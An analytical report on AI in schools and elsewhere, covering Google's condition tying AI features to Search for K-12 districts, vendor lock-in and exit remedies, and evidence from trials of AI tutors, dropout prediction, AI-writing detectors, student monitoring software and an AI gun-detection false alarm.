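In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to younger students in Google Classroom, and in September New York and Los Angeles paused student use of generative AI. On November 3, Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced a change of policy with new controls for schools in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would all be off for school students until an administrator turned them on, according to the passages quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026).

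Phillips had told reporters the day before that schools wanting AI off had "the choice to not have Search on at all," according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). The change was due to start in January 2027.

Google clarified on X that schools could turn off its separate AI products and keep Search, but could not turn off the AI features within Search. Some early coverage had made the condition sound broader. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) reported that schools would lose Search if they declined tools such as Notebook.

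| Google product or feature | Can a district keep it off and still use Google Search? |
|---|---|
| Gemini chatbot | Yes |
| Gemini Notebook | Yes |
| AI Overview, the summary above the search results | No |
| AI Mode, a chatbot-style way to search | No |

One reason Google gave was that schools had asked for more control. The new defaults give them some, since Gemini now stays off unless a district wants it. Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026) reposts a passage in which Phillips told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Google also said it was changing Search to suit students. It planned to pilot a feature called Guided Learning in some American schools in November. A student who pastes in a physics problem gets prompts to work through it instead of an answer.

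The claim about integration is partly convincing. Google has long used machine learning to interpret queries and rank results, and it could hardly remove that for schools. But the AI summary is a box at the top of the page, and in 2024 Google added a "Web" filter that shows only links. Google could probably offer schools a page without the box, though it would have to maintain another version of its main product.

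Critics attacked Google's policy within hours. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, accused the company of using a search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI" (Ortutay, 2026, *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject AI*).

#### Los Angeles switches off the summaries

The Los Angeles school district, which has about half a million students, had already disabled AI Mode on students' school devices at the start of the school year. On Friday, November 13, members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overview had also disappeared from students' laptops, though the district made no announcement. According to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), the group confirmed the change by asking parents to send videos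 of their children's screens, and then contacted the district.

The district called the suspension temporary and said it wanted students' experiences to be "age-appropriate and safe." It had probably used another company's software to hide the summaries. Fairfax County in Virginia developed browser plug-ins for the same purpose. Such tools let a district keep Google Search without the summaries, but Google could break them by changing its results page, perhaps without meaning to.

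These parents got what they wanted within three days, which is unusually fast. They still had to work out from their children's laptops what the district had done. Families that found the summaries useful had no more warning than the campaigners did.

#### The letter and the lawsuit

On December 1, Democratic members of Congress, including Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Department of Justice and the FTC to investigate Google. In their letter, quoted in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), they accuse Google of using its dominance in search to get ahead of other AI tutoring companies. They also object that Google is still refining Guided Learning, which would make students test subjects at public expense.

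The same day, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court in Marshall, Texas, against Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind. They want a declaration and an order that Google disable the AI features in its education products, but no damages. They allege in the complaint that the products are defective and that Google used a monopoly position in education to coerce schools, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from their lawyers at Tech Justice Law.

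Google replied that it builds tools to support learning, not to maximise screen time, and that schools control the technology in their classrooms. It said it would review the claims. The parents are asking for more than the right to refuse AI. If the court ordered Google to remove the features from all its education products, districts that wanted them would lose them too. An order letting each district choose would address the complaint about coercion, but not the complaint that the products are dangerous.

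Neither the letter nor the lawsuit had produced a decision by early December, and Google's condition remained in place. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) describes resistance in both Chicago and Los Angeles, and software companies competing to sell districts a workaround.

#### Lock-in, bundling or both?

The condition on Search is a clear case of bundling. Many districts want search results without AI summaries, but Google will only supply them together. Under American antitrust law, tying one product to another can be illegal if the seller has market power in the first and customers want the second separately. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google has appealed. It can answer a tying claim by arguing that a summary is a feature of a search engine, like spelling correction, and not a second product.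 That defence seems weaker against the lawmakers' version of the complaint, because other companies already sell AI tutors as separate products.

Lock-in is harder to find in Google Search itself, because a district can turn it off and keep its Chromebooks, Google Docs and Classroom. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, points out that students can use other search engines, although districts would have to check each one's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with school systems. Schools do not pay for Google Search or for most of its rivals, so the price term drops out of the model and a district leaves if *w·H* exceeds *S*. The switching cost might be a few weeks' work for the IT department and some complaints from teachers.

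Lock-in to Google's other products weakens a district's bargaining position. Some districts have considered dropping Google altogether, and Los Angeles's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that the district was not bound to the company. But leaving would require most districts to replace their laptops and move every lesson plan, and Google knows this. Even Los Angeles has only about one student for every 300 of the 150 million students and teachers who use Google Classroom worldwide. If districts could leave the whole suite easily, Google would have more to lose in a dispute over one box of text.

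Google has another reason to care which search engine a 12-year-old uses, because the child may keep using it as an adult. Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy by campaigners for strict limits on AI in schools, quotes an internal Google slide deck released in court documents: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." This shows that at least some people at Google saw schools as a source of future customers. It doesn't show that this was why Google refused to separate AI from Search in 2026, and a company can also earn loyalty by making a good product. Still, a district that accepts free software may be giving the vendor something valuable in return, since its students will be used to the vendor's products when they leave.

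### Helsingør's Chromebooks

The Danish municipality of Helsingør found it hard to stop using Google's products even under a legal order. In 2019 a father complained after learning that his son's school Google account had given the boy a YouTube account. In 2021 the Danish data protection authority ordered the municipality to assess the risks properly. In July 2022, a few weeks before the new school year, it found the assessment inadequate and banned Helsingør from processing students' data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace.

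In September the authority suspended the ban while the municipality worked on meeting the law's requirements, so students got their laptops back with the main questions unresolved. In January 2024 the authority widened the case to 53 of Denmark's 98 municipalities and ordered them to stop sharing students' data for Google's own product development. The municipalities kept the Chromebooks, and that summer their national association reported that Google's terms had changed and that from August the schools would no longer pass on data for the disputed purposes.

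The lock-in here was stronger than in the Search dispute. Many Danish schools used other companies' products, but Helsingør could not move its lessons to those products in a few weeks. Leaving suddenly would also have harmed the students whose privacy the authority was trying to protect.

In the model's terms, the authority increased *w*, because the municipalities now had to take seriously a privacy harm they had previously given little weight. They could then stay with Google on better terms, which suited them more than leaving. Getting there took about five years from the father's complaint, and it required a regulator that could issue bans and joint pressure from half the country's municipalities. No regulator plays quite this role for an American school district, and the lawsuit in Texas is partly an attempt to get a court to do so.

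### Health records companies as suppliers of AI

Hospitals face much higher switching costs than schools. When Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, moved to Epic's records system in the 2010s, it expected the move to cost about $1.2 billion, mostly for consultants, support staff and revenue lost during the changeover rather than for the software. A hospital that has just made such a move will not make another only because a rival vendor has a better AI model.

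A hospital's records vendor has an advantage when the hospital wants AI. Tools from Epic, one such vendor, can read the chart and show a nurse the results on a screen she already has open. The hospital does not need a new contract or another security review, and it may not need to compare products. Hundreds of American hospitals that already kept their records with Epic also used its warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

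This advantage varies by task. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, hospitals got generative AI from third parties more often than from their records vendor, but most of those that used AI to write messages to patients relied on the records vendor alone. This is probably because some tasks depend more closely on the record than others. An AI scribe can capture a conversation through its own microphone and send the finished note to the records system, whereas patients' messages usually arrive inside the records vendor's portal.

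Third-party vendors of AI scribes did well partly because Epic let them connect to its records system. In August 2025 Epic announced its own scribe, built with Microsoft's technology. The other vendors now compete with Epic while depending on it for access to hospitals' records. If Epic gave its own scribe better access than theirs, a hospital might choose Epic's for convenience even if another scribe wrote more accurate notes.

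Hospitals can usually leave an AI function off and keep the records system, so this bundling is looser than Google's bundling of Search. But the result for a patient can be similar. The hospital uses the model that comes with its records system, and a patient who objects cannot switch to a competing model because the hospital never seriously considered one.

### The benefits of staying with one vendor

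Integration saves work. A physician whose scribe puts the note straight into the chart does not have to copy and paste it, and she is less likely to put it in the wrong patient's record. A teacher can give an assignment to a class without typing in 28 names. Google's *AI and learning* promotes free AI tools in Classroom that help teachers plan lessons and do administrative work. A small district with two IT staff may be able to support only free tools in a familiar program.

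A single vendor can also be safer, because every additional company that holds students' data could leak it. But if many schools use the same vendor, one leak can affect them all. In December 2024, hackers got into PowerSchool's systems and took records from schools across North America.

Given these benefits, a buyer may sensibly choose a product that will be hard to leave. Some remedies for lock-in preserve most of the benefits, but others require the buyer to give up some daily convenience.

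### Making it easier to leave

Data portability means that a buyer can take its data in a form that another vendor can use. Good evidence from the telephone industry shows that portability can help buyers. Until May 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free telephone company lost its number, which might be printed on its trucks. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices after businesses could keep their numbers, so even customers who did not switch gained.

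But a telephone number is much simpler than a medical record. By the end of 2023, American rules required certified health records systems to be able to export all their patients' data. The vendor had to publish a description of the file format but could use its own. A hospital may therefore be able to export its data but still need months to load them into another system. A buyer of an AI product should also ask for the prompts, quizzes and other material its staff created, and for the logs of what the system told people.

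Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services, including much online software, a right to switch vendors. A vendor generally cannot demand more than two months' notice and must help with the move. From January 12, 2027, it cannot charge for the switch, though it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Customers must still cover their own switching costs, such as retraining 3,000 teachers.

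Exit clauses can cover some of what the law leaves out. A district could require the vendor to help with migration, keep the old system running in the meantime, and let the district leave without penalty if the vendor adds an AI feature that the district cannot turn off. If such terms cut the invented district's switching cost from $1.5 million to $900,000, the harm needed to make it leave would fall from $1.2 million to $600,000 if the district counted all the harm, and from $4.8 million to $2.4 million if it counted a quarter. A district that ignored harm would still stay, because its $300,000 in savings would not cover the switching cost. Making it easier to leave therefore helps students only if someone at the district takes their complaints into account.

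A one-year contract gives a buyer more chances to negotiate, but if replacing the system takes two years, the vendor has little reason to worry about each renewal. The buyer may also pay more, because the vendor's income is less certain. Short contracts suit a new AI product that few people depend on yet, when the buyer expects better or cheaper products to appear soon.

Open standards reduce the cost of connecting products from different companies. Hospitals have FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data, and schools have OneRoster, which does the same for class lists. A hospital can then try a new AI scribe without replacing its records system. But standards tend to lag behind new products. A standard for class lists does not specify how one AI tutor should read another's assessment of a student. A vendor may also follow the standard for basic functions but make its best features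 work only with its own products.

Joint buying mainly helps buyers get better terms without leaving. Google would lose more business if fifty districts left than if one did, and districts that negotiate together can share the cost of lawyers and testing. The Danish municipalities' success is encouraging, but a regulator had set a deadline, and nobody knows whether Google would have changed its terms without it. But if fifty districts award one company a contract, its rivals may struggle to survive, which could leave the districts with fewer alternatives in a later dispute or when the contract ends. They could reduce that risk by negotiating common terms on data and AI features, then letting each district choose among several vendors that accept them.

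For most buyers, good export rights and exit clauses are the best place to start. They cost little while the buyer is content, and they let staff keep using products that work well together. Buying from several vendors makes more sense for a large hospital group that can afford to connect the products than for a school district with two IT staff. Free products are the hardest case, because the buyer often accepts standard terms with a click and has no payment to withhold. A district can still keep a second search engine approved and tested, so that students have an alternative if it turns the first one off.

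## Evidence of harm and benefit in schools

A district that keeps an AI product because teachers and students like it may be making a mistake, since people often misjudge how much software helps them learn. A good study compares the product with what students would otherwise have had, such as a teacher, a textbook or another maths program. It also tests students without the tool, because a student can do well with a chatbot and still be unable to solve the same problems alone. The test should come well after the lesson, because a school wants its students to remember fractions next year, and a test at the end of the lesson can't show whether they will.

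AI can harm students by reducing how much they learn or by wrongly flagging them as cheats, likely dropouts or a danger to someone. Monitoring itself may also harm them, for instance if a student stops writing about her worries in documents that the school scans. Researchers can measure effects on learning with randomised trials, and there are now dozens of these. Wrong flags mostly come to light through lawsuits and journalists' requests for records. The effects of monitoring are the hardest to study, because a student who keeps something to herself leaves no record of it.

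### A chatbot in Turkish maths classes

The best-known evidence of harm to learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops.

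The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

During practice, students with only their books scored an average of 28 out of 100. GPT Base raised that by 14 points, or 48%, and GPT Tutor by 36 points, or 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with books averaged 32. Those who had used GPT Base scored about 5 points, or 17%, lower, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those with books. The estimate for GPT Base is fairly imprecise, and a true loss of anywhere from 1 to 10 points would fit the data.

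The most common message students sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it that question ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. They concluded that its wrong answers were a smaller problem than students' use of it as a crutch, which meant they missed the practice they needed.

Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than their classmates, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A school that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit it didn't have.

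This trial does well on two of the three requirements because it had a realistic comparison group and tested students without the tool. But the exam came at the end of the same session, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted. The trial also covered only one subject at one school, with a model that is now three years old. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. More recent models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students could still copy their answers.

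The OECD warned in its 2026 education outlook that better performance with AI may not lead to lasting learning. According to Atagün, in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, the OECD illustrates the point with a trial of about 1,000 Turkish high school students. This appears to be the same trial, so the warning is only partly independent support for its findings.

### AI for tutors and teachers

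AI can also affect students through the people who teach them. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that suggests replies to human tutors while they help students by text chat. Tutors can use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 in a school district in the southern United States. It involved 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, most of them from low-income families.

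The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool and compared their students with students who got the same tutoring without AI. At the end of a lesson, students took a short test that they had to pass before moving on. Students were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic if their tutor had the tool, and 9 points more likely if that tutor had a lower rating. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

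The evidence on lasting learning is weaker. The researchers had planned to look at end-of-year maths scores, but a student might get a tutor with the tool one day and a tutor without it the next, so they could only make a rough calculation. It suggested that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which would move an average student up by about one percentile.

Giving teachers a broader tool had worse results. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave randomly chosen teachers in a chain of Turkish schools a chatbot to help with their work for a semester. Most used it to produce lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and the students rated these courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Average exam scores did not change, but scores and confidence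 fell among students of lower-performing teachers.

Nobody had told these students that their teachers were using AI, so they were not reacting to knowing about it. A likely explanation is that many teachers accepted the chatbot's material with few changes, which made the lessons duller. Tutor CoPilot gave tutors advice about one student's mistake at a time, which left more of the work to the tutor. The two trials also differed in country, age group and subject, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

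Google and the maths platform Eedi tested supervised AI tutoring with 165 students in five British secondary schools. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to students, and expert tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a tiny edit, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The vendors ran this small trial themselves.

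*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. This was partly true, because a person approved every message, but a machine had written most of them, and students who would have wanted to know that had no way to find out. This also raises a question about consent that can't be answered with test scores.

### Two years with an AI tutor

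Oreopoulos and Low ran one of the largest and longest trials of an AI tutor in ordinary public schools. The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in maths already had to attend a daily catch-up session of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades within the schools, students spent this session on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which included teachers' lessons, worksheets and other maths software.

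In a randomized trial of Khan Academy, scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. The estimated gain for a student who took part for the whole second year was 0.14. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers to focus on that last figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable estimate of the program's effect on students who stay in it. A district deciding whether to buy the program should also consider the smaller figures, because they include students who left the catch-up sessions during the year.

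Neither figure shows what the AI added. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without Khanmigo imply about the same gain per hour of practice. The school could require students to attend but couldn't make them ask the tutor for help, and they hardly used it. Although 96% tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and just 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

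Students also made little use of an AI tutoring program in a study that LA School Report described. They were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

A second trial in Hamilton County, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), isolated the AI's effect better. More than 6,000 middle school students used the same maths platform, NUMI, with or without an AI tutor. Some could move on freely, while others had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. Students with AI worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, but they were more likely to get the next one right after a mistake.

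A week later, the students took a short test without the platform. The AI tutor had no clear effect overall. Among students who had been required to get three correct answers in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised. That result was only marginally significant, and it was one of several the researchers examined, so chance could explain it. It fits the idea that a tutor is more useful when students can't skip what they don't understand.

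### Larger gains, and reasons to be careful with them

Some recent trials found larger gains. In one, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI studied 1,423 students in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's Guided Learning in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The students worked in pairs, and their teachers set the objectives and led class discussions. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with normal lessons, with larger gains for students who were already better at maths. This is encouraging, but other parts of the programme, such as the teachers' preparation and the work in pairs, may have contributed, so an American district that buys only the software should not expect the same result.

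Some of the better results come from studies of university students. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found that AI improved learning when instructors designed it for their own courses. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI. Among those who used it, 61% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and 9% mainly had it do the writing. The gains seemed to fade among students who mainly had AI do the writing, but students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other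 ways.

These were adults at a selective college, with a fixed amount of time and a proctor in the room. A 12-year-old who wants to finish her homework before dinner may use the same chatbot very differently.

### The overall picture

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated a review for SCALE, an education research group at Stanford University. They found 52 papers strong enough to support conclusions about cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Forty-two examined tools for students and 12 tools for educators, with some overlap. Most of the research on students took place in universities. Of the 28 new papers on students, only five came from American schools.

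Walker and colleagues concluded that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use has consistent effects. Students often enjoy AI tools that do not improve their learning. In one study in England of 344 students aged 14 and 15, those who took notes remembered more than those who only used a chatbot, yet the students preferred the chatbot. The review found no evidence yet on whether any gains last.

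The benefits to teachers are sometimes clearer. In a trial in England, science teachers who prepared lessons with ChatGPT saved about 25 minutes a week, and reviewers found no loss of quality in their plans. In Brazil, AI feedback on writing raised essay scores in a program that covered about 19,000 public school students, and adding human graders did not raise them further. Schools short of staff could gain a lot from a tool like that. In the Turkish trial of a chatbot for teachers, however, good lesson plans did not guarantee interested students, which is a reason to check the effects on students as well.

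Most of the papers have not been peer reviewed. A language model did part of the screening, so the review may have missed some good studies. The more important limitation is what researchers chose to study. Trials usually test products that someone hopes will work, with researchers on hand and teachers who agreed to take part. Districts also use AI features added through software updates, and hardly anyone has run trials of those.

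#### Tests of AI search

Common Sense Media reports that about three-quarters of American teenagers and tweens use or interact with AI summaries in search results. It also ran 180 tests of AI search features. LA School Report described the tests under a heading in which it said Google's AI "short-circuits" learning.

Tests like these can quickly find bad answers or show whether a search engine solves a homework problem before a student has tried it, but they cannot show what students learn. A researcher typing in a question does not behave like a student with an essay due, and some students may read past the summary to the links. The tests also don't measure what a student would have remembered after an ordinary search, which can turn up a finished answer too. To measure the effect on learning, a district could give some schools search with summaries and others search without them, then test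 the students a few weeks later. Google's decision not to offer the two separately makes this harder.

### Predicting who will drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a risk score for each student in the middle grades so that staff could help early. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, attendance and discipline, as well as race and family income.

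*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), by Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe, evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. It found that the system ranked students by risk accurately. To test whether the system helped students, the researchers compared those whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for a high-risk label. These students were otherwise almost the same, so a higher graduation rate among those labelled high-risk would suggest that the label had led schools to help them. The system may have raised graduation by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

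One reason may be that a score helps students only if schools act on it. The state gave schools no firm guidance on how to respond and did not systematically record what they did. A school with one overworked counsellor might have looked at the list and changed nothing.

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. High-risk students were concentrated in certain schools and districts, so the state could have directed help about as well by looking only at schools and districts, without labelling any child.

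The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in April 2023 that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The state education department's own analysis had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. The department's spokeswoman denied that the system was racist and said its results reflected the wider school system.

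Both findings about accuracy can be true. Suppose 25% of students labeled high-risk fail to graduate on time, compared with 4% of the rest. The system is good at sorting students, but three out of four high-risk labels are still wrong. Some labeled students may have graduated on time because a teacher stepped in, so a warning that worked would look like an error. But Perdomo and colleagues found at most a small effect on graduation, so such help can't explain most of the errors.

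The harm from a wrong label depends on what adults do with it. A teacher who offers extra help to a student who didn't need it does little harm, but one who expects less of the student from then on could harm him for years. Neither study measured the effect of lowered expectations. Students The Markup spoke to had not known about the scores, so they could not have corrected a wrong one.

In an opinion article in The Hechinger Report, Shauna Knox, who runs an education company, raises a similar concern about grading, citing a study in which an AI grader gave lower scores to essays by Black students than to essays by Asian students. Human scores already showed the gap, so replacing the software with human graders would not have removed it. But if a district uses the same software in every school, the software's bias may be harder to escape than one teacher's.

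### Accusations of cheating

Schools and universities also use software that estimates whether a student or a machine wrote an essay. A false positive, in which the software flags an essay that the student wrote, can lead to a failing grade for honest work.

For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test before ChatGPT existed. On average the detectors misclassified 61% of them as AI-generated, and all seven misclassified about a fifth. The same detectors made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors used predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

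The best detectors have improved since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the strongest commercial product flagged almost no human writing unless the passage was short. A free open-source detector still wrongly flagged a lot of human writing. They tested texts such as news articles and product reviews, so the results are weaker evidence of how detectors treat students writing in a second language. A school also needs to know which product it has, because the accuracy of the best one isn't evidence that the others are accurate.

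Even a low error rate produces many false accusations in a large institution. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it noted that students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before. Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

Courts have considered what evidence schools had besides a detector's result. In November 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to order Hingham High School to change a student's grade after it disciplined him for using AI on a history project. A detector had flagged his work, but the school also had his revision history, which showed that he had spent much less time on the project than his classmates, and his citations included books that did not exist. In January 2026 a New York judge found no valid basis for Adelphi University's decision against Orion Newby, a student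 whose history paper Turnitin had flagged, and ordered the university to clear his record.

A student accused only because an AI-writing detector flagged her essay can't easily prove that she wrote it herself. Drafts and a conversation about the essay are better evidence for both sides, but they take a teacher longer, which is one reason schools bought detectors.

### Software that looks for danger

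Gaggle scans what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of suicide, violence and other dangers, and alerts school staff. The Associated Press investigated it in two reports in 2025, the first with The Seattle Times. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged nearly two-thirds non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

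Some alerts had serious consequences. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her. Police arrested her the same morning. According to a lawsuit, they strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the message as a chance to teach her. Most of the harm came from how the adults responded, since the software had correctly found a message about killing and a more accurate system might have flagged it too.

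School staff also told the reporters that they had reached some students in time because of an alert, and there is no good reason to doubt that this happens. But the reporters found no independent research showing that such software reduces suicide or violence, and a single student's case cannot show whether a friend or teacher would have noticed without the alert.

The first report also showed that monitoring can expose the private writing of students whom nobody suspects of anything. The district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave the reporters nearly 3,500 student documents that Gaggle had flagged, without removing names. Students had written about depression, abuse and their sexuality. Students who know that the school reads such writing may not write it, or may move to a personal phone, where no adult will see that they need help. Monitoring could then miss some of the students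 it is meant to help. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

#### Why most alerts can be false

When the danger is rare, even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical district of 50,000 students, 50 are in danger. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other students would flag 45 students who are in danger and 999 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
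|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not in danger | 999 | 48,951 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,044 | 48,956 | 50,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,044 alerts are true, or about 4%. In general, if *p* is the share of students in danger, *s* the share of those the monitor catches and *f* the share of the others it wrongly flags, then

*share of alerts that are true = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)*

With *p* at one in a thousand, wrongly flagging 2% of safe students produces far more false alerts than true ones. To make half the alerts true, the vendor would have to cut *f*, the share of safe students wrongly flagged, from 2% to about 0.09%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this monitor as 98% accurate, and a school board might easily take that to mean that 98% of alerts are real.

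The figures do not describe Gaggle. In Lawrence, officials thought more than a third of incidents deserved attention, which is much better than 4%. Gaggle's staff review material before it reaches a school, and many of the things Gaggle looks for are more common than a student in immediate danger. Lawrence could not count the cases the software missed.

Vendors reply that one life saved may justify many false alarms, and few parents would object to 22 unnecessary conversations if the next one saved a child. But not every true alert saves a life. Suppose adults already knew about 30 of the 45 students, and helping the other 15 prevented serious harm to three. The district would have 333 false alarms for each serious harm prevented.

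The software could still do more good than harm, depending on what follows an alert. If each false alarm led to a five-minute talk with a counsellor, the 999 false alarms would take about 83 hours, which a large district can manage. If 1% of them led to a police search, about ten innocent students a year would be searched. A district can therefore improve the balance of benefit and harm without better software by deciding in advance who reads an alert and when to involve the police. It would also need to know how many students the software finds that nobody else would have, which a vendor's count of alerts doesn't show.

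#### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. An Omnilert camera system that uses AI to look for guns flagged his crumpled Doritos bag as a possible gun. Police officers arrived with their guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

The district's safety staff had already reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. The principal had not seen the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that the process had worked as intended, because the software had flagged a possible threat for people to check.

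Human review caught the mistake, but the news did not reach the people who acted on the alert. A false gun alert is also far more dangerous than a wrong dropout score, because armed officers have a few seconds to decide whether a teenager is a threat. *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, lists software that labels objects as weapons among the systems that states should ban or strictly limit in schools. A ban would prevent incidents like this one, but it would also remove any chance of the software spotting a real gun early. Nobody has good figures on how often the software spots one.

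### How much of the harm comes from lack of choice

Most of these studies compare students who had a system with students who did not. None of the trials described here compared students who had to use a product with students who could choose between it and a decent alternative, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect of having no choice.

Much of the harm to learning would probably arise even if schools bought no AI systems, since students used ChatGPT for homework before their schools bought anything. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined records from ALEKS, a maths platform, before and after ChatGPT's release. Older students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on graph problems, which were harder to paste. On later supervised questions, their odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% on the easily pasted problems relative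 to the graph problems. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the records did not show who was using a chatbot, but the pattern fits the Turkish results.

An opt-out would do little for these students because they like the tool and don't notice the harm. Compulsion may help in some cases. The gains in Tennessee came from practice in sessions that students had to attend, and NUMI's AI tutor looked most useful where students had to master a topic before moving on. Schools make children do many things that are good for them, and using an effective maths program could be one of them.

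Schools can still make things worse by giving students a poor tool they would never have looked for. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, accepted part of this when he told Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, that AI can hinder students' progress when schools deploy it casually and without teachers' oversight. The pauses on student AI in New York and Los Angeles may reduce this harm, but they do not cover the AI students use on their own phones.

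Lack of choice matters more when software wrongly flags a student. A student who can decline an AI-writing detector and discuss her essay with the teacher has a way to avoid a false accusation, although consent would not have prevented the software from mistaking the bag of chips for a gun. Monitoring for danger is harder to make optional because students who are planning to hurt themselves may be the first to opt out, so the software would mainly cover the students who need it least.

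Lack of choice is probably part of the harm of surveillance. Many people would show a diary to a counsellor they trusted but would be distressed to learn that the counsellor had read it without asking. The burden also falls more heavily on poorer families, because a student with her own laptop can keep her private writing off the school's account, while a classmate whose only computer belongs to the school cannot.

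A district could learn something about a new tool's harms and benefits at little cost by introducing it in stages. It could require the tool in some schools, offer it alongside an alternative in others, and leave the rest as they are for a term. It could then test all the students without letting them use the tool, and ask them what they had stopped writing or searching for on their school laptops.

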